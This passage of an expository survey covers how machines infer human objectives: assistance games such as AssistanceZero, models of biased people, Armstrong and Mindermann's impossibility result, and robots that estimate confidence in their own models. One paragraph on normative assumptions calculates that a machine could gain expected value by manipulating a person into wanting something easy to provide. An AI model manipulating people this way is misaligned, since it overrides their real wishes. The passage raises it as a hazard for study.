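For years, researchers tested assistance games on tiny problems, typically with ten or fewer possible objectives. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible objectives. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and only the person can see the plan. Each correct change earns one point and each incorrect change loses one.

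A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. That search needs to know the reward and the next state, which here depend on the hidden plan and on the person. A neural network therefore makes four predictions from the history so far:

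- which action the assistant should take;
- how much reward will follow;
- which type of block belongs at each location;
- what the person will do next.

The search uses these predictions to compare possible actions, and training then uses the results to improve the predictions. Working with the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house, while the best version of the standard method built about 7 percent.

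The assistant also needs a behavioural model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models. One that approximated Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions very badly and finished houses much too fast. Models that imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a combination of imitation and planning, which predicted nearly as well as pure imitation and built at about the human pace. They then compared assistants on houses not used in training:

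| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Building actions by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to predict what people do next | 2.3% | 240 |
| The same, then trained to imitate a human assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Human participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. AssistanceZero also reduced the number of actions participants needed to take. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and a person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

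This is good evidence that a machine can plan under uncertainty about an enormous number of objectives. It doesn't test what happens when the person's objective is missing from those the machine considers, because the network can represent any arrangement of blocks and the experimenters told participants which house to build. Somebody playing for fun might want to build the roof themselves, which an arrangement of blocks can't express.

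Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as actions and task descriptions as objectives. An assistant trained over a whole conversation would have a reason to ask what the user means. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops such a game, in which the assistant can ask the user questions or act, and either can end the conversation. Its tests use language models as simulated users and deliberately give the assistant a model of the user's behaviour that differs from the simulator, so they include some error in that model.

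*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a performance guarantee for repeated assistance games, in which the person's objective can change every round. Over many rounds, the average reward of the person and the assistant approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. The person has to follow an algorithm too, which few people would do in practice. The assistant needs no list of candidate objectives because it observes the reward after every round, so a household robot could use this method only if someone told it how well it had done each time.

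## Biased people and the limits of simplicity, 2015 to 2021

A machine can infer the wrong objective, even when the right one is among its candidates, if its model of how the person chooses is wrong. The Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as random, so they should average out over many observations, but people often repeat the same mistake. Starting in 2015, researchers built such mistakes into the behavioural model. Some of them argued that no amount of behaviour can separate a person's mistakes from their wishes without further assumptions.

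### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer a person's preferences together with their false beliefs and lack of self-control. They model lack of self-control as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an outcome d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, the person changes their mind and takes the $100. The standard model, which uses a constant discount factor γ, never produces this reversal.

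The value of an action a that lies d steps ahead is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1),

where U is the utility, or reward. When the time comes to act, d is 0 and the person follows the Boltzmann rule. People differ in how they predict their own later action, a′. A *naive* person expects to see things then as they do now, and uses the delay d + 1 to predict it. A *sophisticated* person knows that whatever is close at hand will tempt them, and uses a delay of 0.

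In the main example, someone walks through a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. A naive walker who prefers the café takes the shortest route there, comes to a donut shop on the way, and goes in. A sophisticated walker with the same tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The inference applies Bayes' rule to all the unknowns at once: the utilities, the person's beliefs, k, the amount of random noise, and whether the person is naive, is sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. The first walk implies that the person is either very erratic or naive. A naive person who set out for the café must like it more than the donut shop, but not by enough to resist the donuts. False beliefs can also explain a choice. If a noodle shop on the longer route turns out to be closed, the second walker may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

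In three walks, the person ends up at the donut shop twice and takes the longer route to the café once. The method assigns a 59 percent probability to their preferring the café. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that they prefer donuts and has to treat the café trip as noise.

Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 percent thought that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with their model, but the margin of error is 7 points, so the result is also compatible with an even split. A separate experiment gives stronger support. Its 120 participants saw earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, and they rated temptation the most plausible explanation of both routes. The walkers, like the aliens in Baker and colleagues' experiments, are imaginary, so there are no real preferences to compare with people's judgments.

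### Nine days of putting off a paper

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe a case in which repeated lapses look like a preference. A woman has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort and later brings a reward of R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. She relaxes for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth. A perfect planner would write it on the first day if R were above 1, and would never write it otherwise. If we assume she plans perfectly, each day of waiting looks like evidence that she doesn't care about the paper.

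Hyperbolic discounting can explain the same behaviour in someone who cares a lot. Suppose that she is naive, that k = 1, and that the reward arrives a day after the work. Ignoring the slight cost of delay, she sees her options each morning as

- writing today: −1 + R/2;
- writing tomorrow: −1/2 + R/3.

She prefers to wait until tomorrow whenever R is below 3. On the ninth day she can no longer put it off, and she prefers writing to giving up if R is above 2. With R = 2.5, she therefore delays eight times and writes on the ninth day.

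The table shows what a machine would infer with β = 20 if it started with equal probability on each of a few invented candidates. In the middle column, the candidates are two people who don't discount, one with R = 0.5 ("doesn't care") and one with R = 2.5. The last column adds the procrastinator.

| Behaviour so far | Posterior for "doesn't care", without the procrastinator | Posterior for "doesn't care", with the procrastinator |
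|---|---|---|
| Six days of waiting | 98% | 73% |
| Eight days of waiting | 99.6% | 80% |
| Eight days of waiting, then writing | 1% | 0.02% |

Both versions recover once she writes the paper, but an assistant that had acted on the first version after six days might have deleted the paper from her calendar. Steinhardt and Evans also inferred the amount of noise, and found a weaker recovery. After six days, their model without discounting assigned a very high probability to her not caring. When she finished, its estimate of R rose only to about where it had started, because the model now fitted all nine days as erratic behaviour.

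### Good predictions from the wrong objective

Steinhardt and Evans argue that predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, is a poor test of an inferred objective, because the objective is a hidden variable that never appears in the data. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would bring its score below 99 percent. Choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the wrong objective, and that model would predict that the person would ignore a shortcut to the goal.

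Steinhardt and Evans call it reasonable to argue that the right model would predict best given finer detail, since someone studying for an exam behaves differently from someone who enjoys studying. But they point out that in language modelling, models that ignored the tree structure of sentences had predicted the next word better than models that included it.

In a companion essay, *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt considers shoppers who prefer cold drinks on warm days, in a dataset that doesn't record temperature. The fitted model may attribute the preference to something that happens to vary with temperature, or it may make the shoppers look less decided than they are. More data doesn't remove this error. As a partial remedy, he proposes judging a hidden variable by whether it supports good predictions across many different situations, including hypothetical ones.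 The model of the person who enjoys boring tasks would fail this test once a shortcut was available, because it would wrongly predict that the person wouldn't take it.

But the remedy has a limit. The joint essay gives the example of a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in many different situations, yet most people would hesitate to conclude that an assistant should offer him cigarettes. They might decide that he is addicted, or in denial about his health, but they would base that on their understanding of addiction as well as on his choices.

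### Unlimited data

Paul Christiano had isolated this difficulty in 2015 by assuming away all the others. He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine's task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it wide open.

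He argues that the reason to infer an objective is to do better than the expert, since a machine could match the expert by copying the table. To do better, it must identify the person's mistakes so that it can leave them out, which makes the model of mistakes the most important part of the method. Predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't help to build that model, because even a perfect prediction includes the mistakes without labelling them.

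Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts that this approach would extend to designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that progress in cognitive science might show that the question wasn't well defined rather than answer it.

### A person as a planner and a reward

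In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the problem mathematically. They too assume that the machine already knows the person's whole policy, π, so further observation can't help. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The *planner* p is a function that takes any reward and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair is *compatible* with the observed behaviour if p(R) = π.

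Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy π, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner p that returns π whatever reward it receives.

This ambiguity is worse than an unknown scale or constant, which is usually harmless. Many other ambiguities disappear if the machine can watch an optimal person in enough different environments, but here the planner could still be anything even if the policy covered every environment.

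Three of the compatible pairs are *degenerate*, meaning that they fit the behaviour without explaining it:

- (p_π, 0), an indifferent planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- (p_g, R_π), a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, where R_π is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- (−p_g, −R_π), a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, where the person's own action is worth −1 and any other is worth 0.

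The greedy pair is the construction that made Ng and Russell's test fail once rewards could depend on actions. In a short talk, Armstrong said it implies that every decision we have ever made was the best one possible.

A fourth pair, (−p, −R), reverses the true reward. The planner −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Every pair that fits the person's behavior therefore has a counterpart that also fits, in which the person wants the exact opposite and avoids it as effectively as the original pair has them pursue what they want.

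In the cup example, where the person cares only about keeping the cup at a distance and always takes path 3, the pairs give a helpful robot conflicting advice:

| Planner | Reward | Best path for a robot that serves this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best path | Less closeness is better | Path 3 |
| Takes path 3 whatever the reward | Zero for every path | Any |
| Takes the path with the highest reward | 1 for path 3, 0 for the others | Path 3 |
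| Takes the path with the lowest reward | −1 for path 3, 0 for the others | Path 1 or 2 |
| Takes the worst path | More closeness is better | Path 1 or 2 |

Allowing any planner also removes the warning sign from earlier sections, which was a poor fit to the person's choices. With the Boltzmann rule, "height" and "laptop" each explained those choices worse than a random chooser did. With the indifferent planner, either one explains every trip perfectly. A designer who responds to a bad fit by allowing for more kinds of bias may therefore hide the fact that a feature is missing.

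### No safe policy

A machine that knows it can't identify the reward might look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that there is none. A policy's regret, like a clip's, is its shortfall from the best possible. Let M be the largest regret possible, which some policy π′ suffers under some reward R. Write V_R(π) for the value of any other policy π under R, and V_R\* for the best value available. Then

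regret of π under R = V_R\* − V_R(π);

regret of π under −R ≥ V_R(π) − V_R(π′).

The second line holds because −R reverses the sign of every value, and the best policy under −R must be at least as good as π′. Adding the two lines gives a total regret of at least V_R\* − V_R(π′), which is M. So whatever policy π the machine follows, one of the two compatible rewards gives it a regret of at least M/2, half that of the worst possible policy.

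### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Results like these usually lose their force once simpler explanations get a higher prior probability. Any finite set of points fits infinitely many curves, but scientists still prefer the straight line. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and argue as follows:

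1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy by applying p to R. That takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.
4. Two minus signs turn the true pair into its reverse, so those two are almost equally simple.

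Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to record which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to specify how much of each price was bias. Judgements about what counts as bias vary between cultures, and even a person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore infer that behaviour doesn't contain the necessary information.

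This last step is a conjecture supported by examples. The argument about the reversed reward doesn't depend on it, because even if the true pair were the simplest of all, its opposite would be almost as simple.

### What the argument depends on

The length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true pair takes one character and every other pair takes millions. The result therefore holds only for "reasonable" languages, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as those with short programs for the operations in the proof, such as finding the largest number in a list or reversing a sign. This definition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but ordinary programming languages meet it. Someone who designed a language to favour the true pair would already have to know a great deal about people and build that knowledge into the language.

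Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. If the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, the indifferent planner is still about as simple as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but using the indifferent pair in half of all states and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet that requirement.

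A similar argument could also be made about physics, though people don't generally treat it as a reason to give up on physics. Physicists split what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and one could put the whole history of the universe into the laws and leave the starting conditions empty. But a physicist can set up new starting conditions in a laboratory and see whether the same law holds, while it is much harder to give a person a new reward and see what their planner does with it.

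The theorem's weakest point is its assumption that the planner could be any function, which nobody makes in practice. Assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed pair. Assuming that rewards depend only on the state rules out the greedy pair for many policies, including that of the sentry who paces between two posts. The theorem therefore shows that some assumption has to come from outside the data. It doesn't show that inferring preferences is hopeless, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim that it does.

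### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and no observation of the person can establish them. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person went wrong.

The way someone reaches a decision may be evidence of what they want. In a poker game, a woman holds a strong hand that loses only if her opponent has one particular pair of cards. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but the action is the same. If an observer could see that her decision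 used an estimate based on the cards, the first explanation would be much more plausible. But the observer would have to know that this part of her thinking really was such an estimate, which is hard to establish for a brain.

Steinhardt and Evans discuss another possible assumption, that people's decisions reflect their values better when they have thought for a long time, taken advice or tried out the options. A smoker's considered opinion about smoking would then be better evidence of his values than his decision to have another cigarette.

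A machine that can influence people needs such assumptions even more. Suppose it can manipulate a person into wanting something very easy to provide. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the person's later behaviour fits two explanations: the machine overrode their wishes, or they had always wanted this in those circumstances. Suppose also that satisfying the original wishes is worth at most 10, and satisfying the new ones is worth 300. If the machine assigns the second explanation a probability of 1 percent, and manipulation reduces the value it can achieve under the original wishes from 10 to 9, the expected value of manipulating the person is 0.01 × 300 + 0.99 × 9 = 11.9, compared with 10 for leaving them alone.

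### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how far a few such assumptions would go. Instead of choosing a bias in advance, they trained a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and then tried two further assumptions:

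- The machine knows the person's reward in some tasks. It trains the planner on 7,000 of these, then keeps the planner fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in 1,000 others.
- The machine knows no rewards, but the person is close to optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate a perfect one, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

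The tests used small mazes and 12 simulated people. Some planned perfectly, while others gave in to temptation, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also made random errors. Acting on the inferred rewards earned 90 percent of the maximum on average with the first assumption and 86 percent with the second. Training the same network to assume Boltzmann rationality gave 80 percent, and training it to assume perfect planning gave 67 percent.

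They also measured how well each method predicted people's actions after the walls of the maze had moved. For the simulated person who planned perfectly, the results were:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of the maximum reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning, with no network | 26% | 98% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 62% | 87% |
| Planner that starts out near-optimal, then adjusts | 64% | 89% |
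| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 72% | 3% |

The method that predicted actions best learned almost nothing about the reward. Its only normative assumption was consistent planning, so it could pair a strange planner with a strange reward. The reward was recovered almost perfectly by the worst predictor, which was barely better than guessing among the five possible moves. The table clearly illustrates both parts of Steinhardt and Evans's earlier claim that predicting actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning values.

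Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with an imprecise network. Their full results are more favorable to learning. Exact planning did very well with most people who made no random errors, even biased ones. But it earned only 9 percent with a person who followed the Boltzmann rule, and averaged 72 percent over all 12 people, well below both methods of learning the planner.

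### When a bias is informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person's reward is often easier to infer than a rational person's, provided the machine has a correct model of the bias. They created biases in simulated people by changing one part of the standard planning equation at a time. For example, changing the transition probabilities makes a simulated person too optimistic, and shortening the planning horizon makes them short-sighted. They then gave a machine the correct model of each person and measured the probability it assigned to the true reward.

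In randomly generated decision problems with 64 possible rewards, every kind of bias tested except a distorted perception of gains and losses could, at the right strength, make inference more accurate than it was for a perfectly rational person. At other strengths, particularly extreme ones, many of the biases made inference harder.

A driving simulation shows how a bias can help a machine infer the reward. A driver has to merge into a lane between two cars, and the four candidate rewards differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges the same way under all four, so the machine learns nothing and typically gives the true reward a probability of 25 percent. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges under most of them, but tries to overtake by going off the road if they care enough about speed. This difference raises the probability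 of the true reward to about 50 percent. Boltzmann noise can help too, as it does with comparisons.

These benefits depend on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues made the machine assume that people with other biases were Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be worse than its prior, so it would have done better to ignore the behaviour. In one maze, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see the larger one further away, and the machine infers that the two are worth about the same. Using the wrong model harmed the inferences far more than the differences between biases did.

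The model of a person's bias didn't have to be exact, however. In many cases, a machine given the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. These results come from simulated people with a single bias each. Chan and colleagues say they can't test them directly on real people, who have a mixture of biases and whose true rewards nobody knows.

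Their results favour models that describe how a particular kind of mistake arises. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models a person who plans with limited effort, acts, and plans again. This lets a machine infer the goal even from a plan that fails. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from 2026, assumes that a person's mistakes fade with practice. It proves that some algorithms can infer the reward by watching the person learn, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

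## Robots that ask whether any hypothesis fits, 2018 to 2026

Most of the methods described so far use the rationality coefficient β to describe how careful the person is. From 2018, researchers at Berkeley instead used β to measure how well the robot's own model fits the person's behavior. If a person looks erratic under every objective the robot can consider, the right objective may not be among them.

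### Predicting where a person will walk

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed the idea for a small drone that has to cross a room while a person walks through it. The drone's model assumes that the person takes the shortest route to a known destination. The value of each step is the negative of its length plus the distance that would remain, added together, and the Boltzmann rule turns these values into probabilities. With a high β, the drone predicts that the person will stay within a narrow corridor towards the destination. With β near zero, it predicts that the person could go almost anywhere within reach.

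The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule as the person moves. If the person walks straight to the destination, the high values become more probable. If the person swerves around a coffee spill that isn't in the drone's model, the low values become more probable, the predicted region widens, and the drone gives the person more room. The drone gradually gives old observations less weight, so confidence can recover once the person is back on course.

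Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people, replayed them to a simulated drone, and compared estimating β with fixing it at 0.05 or 10. When the person walked straight to a known destination, estimating β did not worsen the drone's performance. When the person avoided the spill, the drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer to the person and took longer to reach their own goal. When the person headed for a destination missing from the drone's list, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

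When a drone's confidence drops, it can stay further away, but a robot learning what somebody wants has no equally obvious response, because it still has to choose how to do the task.

### Updating the objective and β together

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, applied the idea to a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. In the 2020 paper that inspired the cup example, Bobu and colleagues extended it to demonstrations and named β the robot's *situational confidence*. The robot assigns a probability b(h, β) to every pair of a candidate objective h and a value of β. After seeing data D, it updates all the pairs at once:

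b′(h, β) = P(D | h, β) b(h, β) / Σ P(D | h′, β′) b(h′, β′), summing over every pair.

This is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with one more unknown, β. Doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so β is comparable between candidates only if their weight vectors all have the same length. If the lengths could vary, a poor fit might show up as tiny weights with a large β, and the robot would have no single number to check. Bobu and colleagues therefore fix every length at 1, and β takes over the role of the length. When the maximum entropy method could only penalise height and laptop time, its best fit to the cup example set both weights to zero, which corresponds to β = 0 with lengths fixed at 1.

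In the cup example, suppose β is either 0 or 1. The robot considers two hypotheses, "height" and "laptop", so there are four pairs of hypothesis and β, each with a starting probability of 25 percent. The person cares only about closeness and takes path 3 five times.

| Objective | β | Probability of five trips along path 3 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0 | 0.0041 | 49.9% |
| Height | 0 | 0.0041 | 49.9% |
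| Laptop | 1 | 0.00002 | 0.2% |
| Height | 1 | 0.0000002 | 0.002% |

The robot now gives β = 0 a probability of 99.8 percent. The probability of "laptop" is 50.1 percent, almost exactly where it started, compared with 99.0 percent when β was fixed at 1. When the list of objectives is right, having to infer β as well weakens the inference only slightly. If the person had wanted to avoid the laptop and taken path 2 five times, the robot would have given β = 1 a probability of 98 percent and "laptop" 99 percent.

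The posterior still adds up to one, and the robot still ranks only the options it has, but those options now include the random chooser, represented by β = 0. The odds for β = 0 are about 420 to 1, the same as in the earlier comparison with a random chooser. β therefore falls to near zero only when the candidates predict about as badly as chance. A wrong objective that predicts moderately well gets a moderate β.

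### What to do when confidence is low

Bobu and colleagues suggest several responses, depending on the robot's job:

- stop and ask for clarification if, for every candidate objective, the most probable β is below some threshold;
- ignore the input and carry on with the task;
- choose the plan with the lowest expected cost under the updated probabilities of the objectives;
- do the same, but multiply each objective's cost by β, so that the robot gives priority to what it is most confident about.

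Stopping to ask works well for the cup. With a threshold between 0 and 1, the robot would stop and ask after one trip, because β = 0 is already more probable than β = 1 for both candidates.

Minimising expected cost works less well. At β = 0, every objective predicts the same choices, so the data leave the prior nearly unchanged and the robot effectively ignores the person. After five trips, the expected costs of the three paths are about 1.50, 1.50 and 2.50. The robot is no longer falsely certain about the laptop, but it still prefers either of the first two paths to the third, which the person has shown it five times.

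Multiplying by β is no better in this example. It removes the pairs with β = 0 from the sum, and the other two pairs still favour "laptop" by 102 to 1. The robot therefore takes path 2, as it did before it estimated β. The weighting helps only if the task has other costs that the robot is more confident about, since those would then dominate the plan.

### Measuring wasted effort in a push

A robot that learns while somebody is pushing its arm has no time to compare every pair of weights and β. In the 2018 paper, the robot therefore estimates β first, without knowing the objective, by checking whether the push was an efficient way to produce its effect. In the paper's main example, a person pushes the arm away from her body, which also happens to lower the cup. A robot with a feature for height but none for closeness would ordinarily learn to carry cups lower. But the push was an inefficient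 way to lower the cup, since someone who wanted that would have pushed it straight down.

The derivation, in the 2020 version, goes as follows:

1. Bend the planned path in the direction of the push, u, as in the ordinary correction update, and compute the features of the result, Φ(ζ_H).
2. Of all the pushes that would have produced the same features, find the one that takes the least effort, u\*.
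3. These pushes all score the same on w · Φ, whatever the weights are. The weights therefore cancel out of the Boltzmann rule, and the probability of u is exp(−βλ‖u‖²) divided by the sum of the same expression over all these pushes. Here λ measures how much people dislike effort.
4. Approximate that sum with a bell curve around u\*. If a push consists of k numbers, such as one for each joint, the log probability is −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) + (k/2) log β, plus a constant.
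5. Set the derivative with respect to β to zero, which gives

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)].

The difference in the denominator is the wasted effort. Suppose the robot's model includes only the cup's height, and a push has a sideways part and a downward part. A person moving the cup away from their body pushes 3 units sideways and, by accident, 1 unit down. A push of 1 unit straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so the wasted effort is (3² + 1²) − 1² = 9. With k = 2 and λ = 1, β̂ is 0.11. A person who wants the cup lower might push 1 unit down and 0.1 sideways, which wastes only 0.01 and gives a β̂ of 100.

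The absolute size of β̂ means little, partly because doubling the force of a push divides β̂ by four. The researchers therefore collected pushes for which they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature, and fitted a curve to the β̂ values in each group. They then used these curves and Bayes' rule to convert a new β̂ into p, the probability that some setting of the weights explains the push. If no setting explains it, the model treats the change in features as random noise around the planned path.

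The last step is to find the most probable weights, allowing for both possibilities. With the same bell-shaped prior as in the ordinary update, and with positive weights again meaning that the person likes a feature, the answer is

w = ŵ + αg[Φ(ζ_H) − Φ(ζ_R)],

g = p exp(w · ΔΦ) / [p exp(w · ΔΦ) + (1 − p)N].

ΔΦ is the change in features, Φ(ζ_H) − Φ(ζ_R), and N is the probability density of that change under the noise model. Since w appears on both sides, a computer has to solve the equation numerically. The only difference from the ordinary update is the factor g, which is 1 when the robot is sure that its features explain the push and 0 when it is sure that they don't.

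In the earlier example of pushes onto path 3, the first push changed the robot's weight on laptop time from −1 to −0.2. If g were 0.1, the push would change the weight only to −0.92. The robot would keep planning path 2, and the person would have to push it on every trip. If g stayed at 0.1, the weight would become positive after 13 pushes, so a small g slows the false learning but doesn't prevent it.

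### Three studies of twelve people

In the first study, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee over a laptop, from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights for three features (efficiency, height above the table and closeness to the laptop) and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The sum over all possible paths was too large to compute, so the researchers used 1,500 sample paths. They say this works in practice but has no theoretical justification.

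| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Conclusion from single demonstrations | Conclusion from all 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective with high confidence, for 10 of the 12 | The right objective, with less confidence |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence in every objective | Even lower confidence |
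| The same, from a different starting position | No | "Laptop" with high confidence for some, low confidence for others | Low confidence, with "laptop" slightly ahead |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer | The right objective, with fairly high confidence |

The results in the first two rows are what the researchers had hoped for. In the first, two people came too close to the laptop, which was enough to lower the most probable β for the whole group to about 1, compared with 100 for a good demonstration. In the last row, the robot's definition of the task was part of the problem. The feature added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the best path dropped straight to the table and then ran along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is a natural way to put down a coffee, but the robot treated it as careless.

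In the second study, another 12 people each pushed the arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The robot didn't learn during these trials. The researchers added or removed features afterwards, so the same push could count as explained or unexplained. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot using the ordinary update would have learned something false from them.

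The effect is small despite the low p-value. By the usual conversion, an F value of 9.91 with 521 degrees of freedom means the distinction accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in β̂. Estimates were close to zero for unexplained pushes but ranged widely for explained ones. A low β̂ from a single push is therefore far from conclusive, so it makes sense that the robot uses it to adjust a probability.

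The third study tested learning in a two-by-two design with 12 participants. Each person corrected the robot with β fixed and with β estimated, on tasks where the robot had the relevant feature and on tasks where it did not. The robot either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. Participants first saw the path they were supposed to teach, so the researchers could measure regret, defined here as the difference in features between that path and the one the robot took.

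| | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but they didn't feel that it understood the task any better. A robot without a feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright, so at best it can avoid making worse the parts of the task that it was already doing well.

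### When the check fails

The third row of the demonstration study is the most worrying, because the robot was confident and wrong. Some people who moved the cup away from their body also kept it away from the laptop. The known feature, distance from the laptop, explained their behaviour, so β went up. Bobu and colleagues point out that the robot could still do its original task using the laptop feature. That works only as long as avoiding the laptop also means avoiding the person.

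Adding hypotheses can also keep a robot from detecting that none of them fits. Suppose the cup robot considers a third candidate, in which the person likes height and laptop time equally, with the weights scaled to length 1. All six pairs of objective and β start with equal probability. After five trips along path 3, the probability of β = 0 is 8 percent, compared with 99.8 percent without the third candidate, and the new candidate's total probability is 95 percent. As with the maximum entropy method, the robot wrongly infers that the person likes height and laptop time, so it doesn't detect the missing feature. The robot in the demonstration study avoided this mistake because it could only consider penalties.

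Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with expressive hypothesis spaces. They propose collecting more data, of more varied kinds, so that no single wrong hypothesis can explain all of it. This helps when the set of candidate hypotheses is limited, but a completely unrestricted reward can fit any noisy policy (see the next section).

Low confidence can result from a missing objective, a wrong behavioural model, or a careless person. If a second person makes six trips with the cup, two along each path, the original robot gives β = 0 a probability of 99 percent, about the same as for the person who always takes path 3. Their choices are clearly different, but the robot's estimate of β doesn't distinguish the first person, who has a definite wish that the robot can't represent, from the second, who may have no wish at all.

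### Posterior predictive checks

Statisticians have a more general method for finding out whether a model fits, called a *posterior predictive check*. Donald Rubin described the idea in 1984, and Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern developed it further in 1996. It has four steps:

1. Draw a candidate at random from the posterior.
2. Use it to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one.
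3. Compute some statistic for both datasets, such as the number of trips along path 3.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

For the robot with β fixed at 1, all five simulated trips follow path 3 only about once in 52,000 attempts. Its model therefore fails the check badly, however much probability it assigns to "laptop". The check needs no rival model, whereas estimating β involves comparing the candidates with a random chooser.

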